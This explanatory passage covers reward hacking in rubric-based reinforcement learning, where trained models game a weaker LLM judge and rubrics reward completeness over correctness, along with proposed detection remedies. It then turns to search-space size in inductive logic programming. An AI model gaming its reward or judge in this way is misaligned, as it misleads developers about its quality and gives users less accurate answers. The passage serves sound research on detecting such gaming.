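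A better judge doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. Using the rubric, the three stronger models preferred the medical answers of the model trained with the stronger judge to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. It is far easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong, and in the rubrics that the researchers analysed, about 90% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, while under 9% depended on whether they were correct or avoided something.

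This evidence is limited because the researchers trained each version only once and all the judges were language models. The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving on the physicians' criteria until the end of training, so the claim that its answers got worse depends on trusting the comparisons made without a rubric. The gaming of the weaker judge is better established, and it also appeared in models with 14 and 32 billion weights.

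Researchers have proposed remedies for different stages of training:

- *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.
- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some of the criteria at random at each step, so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. It also has a stronger judge regrade answers every 20 steps. A constant gap between the two judges may only reflect a difference in strictness, but a growing gap suggests gaming.
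- Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge, so that they can see when a model starts to exploit them and test ways of detecting it.
- Mahmoud and colleagues show the trained model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising at about the point where the stronger models' scores peaked. The training reward kept rising, so it gave no reason to stop.

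None of these replaces an assessment that the system never trains on. For the office assistant, that could mean checking a week later whether a sample of files still exists.

Neural reward models also fail in this way. *RubricArmor* cites work from 2023 in which training too hard against a learned reward model lowered scores from a more trusted reward model. Developers can find out which criteria in a rubric a model is gaming and rewrite them, but they can't do this with a neural reward model because it has no explicit list of criteria.

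### Too many rules to search

Sometimes the right rule exists in the language, but the learner can't find it in time. With 20 predicates, negation and at most two conditions, the earlier count was 801 possible rule bodies. More predicates or longer rules raise it quickly:

| Predicates | At most 2 conditions | At most 3 | At most 4 | At most 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 801 | 9,921 | 87,441 | 583,569 |
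| 40 | 3,201 | 82,241 | 1.5 million | 22.6 million |
| 100 | 20,001 | 1.3 million | 64 million | 2.5 billion |

These figures are for single rules about one thing at a time. With 20 predicates and five conditions, there are about 170 billion pairs of rules. *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)* (Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna, 2025) counts at least 3,183,545 possible rules for eight predicates, five of which relate two things, with at most four variables and four literals per rule. Any subset of those rules is a possible program, so the number of possible programs has almost a million digits.

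Current systems avoid searching most of this space. Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna's system uses the background knowledge to discard pointless rules before learning from any examples. For instance, a rule that requires a number to be both odd and even can never apply, and a rule that requires it to be odd and an integer contains a redundant condition. In the best case, ten seconds of this preparation cut the learning time from over ten hours to two seconds. However, the deductions can be wrong if the background knowledge is incomplete. If every purchase on record is irreversible, the system will treat `irreversible` as redundant in any rule about purchases, and developers will have to repeat the preparation when the first refundable booking appears.

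Many of the remaining rules are copies that differ only in their variable names. *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming* (Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo, 2025) removes many of these copies, which in one case cut solving time from over an hour to 17 seconds. The method leaves some copies in because detecting all of them would be too slow. MaxSynth saves time by ruling out programs that are too long to be worthwhile. On the minimal decay game with 10% wrong labels, this reduced the number of programs it tested from 21,025 to 136.

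Such methods can often handle a few dozen predicates and short rules, and one group of Hocquette and Cropper's tasks had 321 predicates. But a new task may take longer than the best reported times. Long rules, recursion and invented predicates can still make the search too slow, which is why Borys and Stepanova taught their robot in three steps. A language model can propose a long rule without working through the alternatives, but there is no guarantee that the rule is the best one.

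Reward models largely avoid this problem because training adjusts their weights without listing the alternatives. But unlike Popper's search, training isn't guaranteed to find the best solution.
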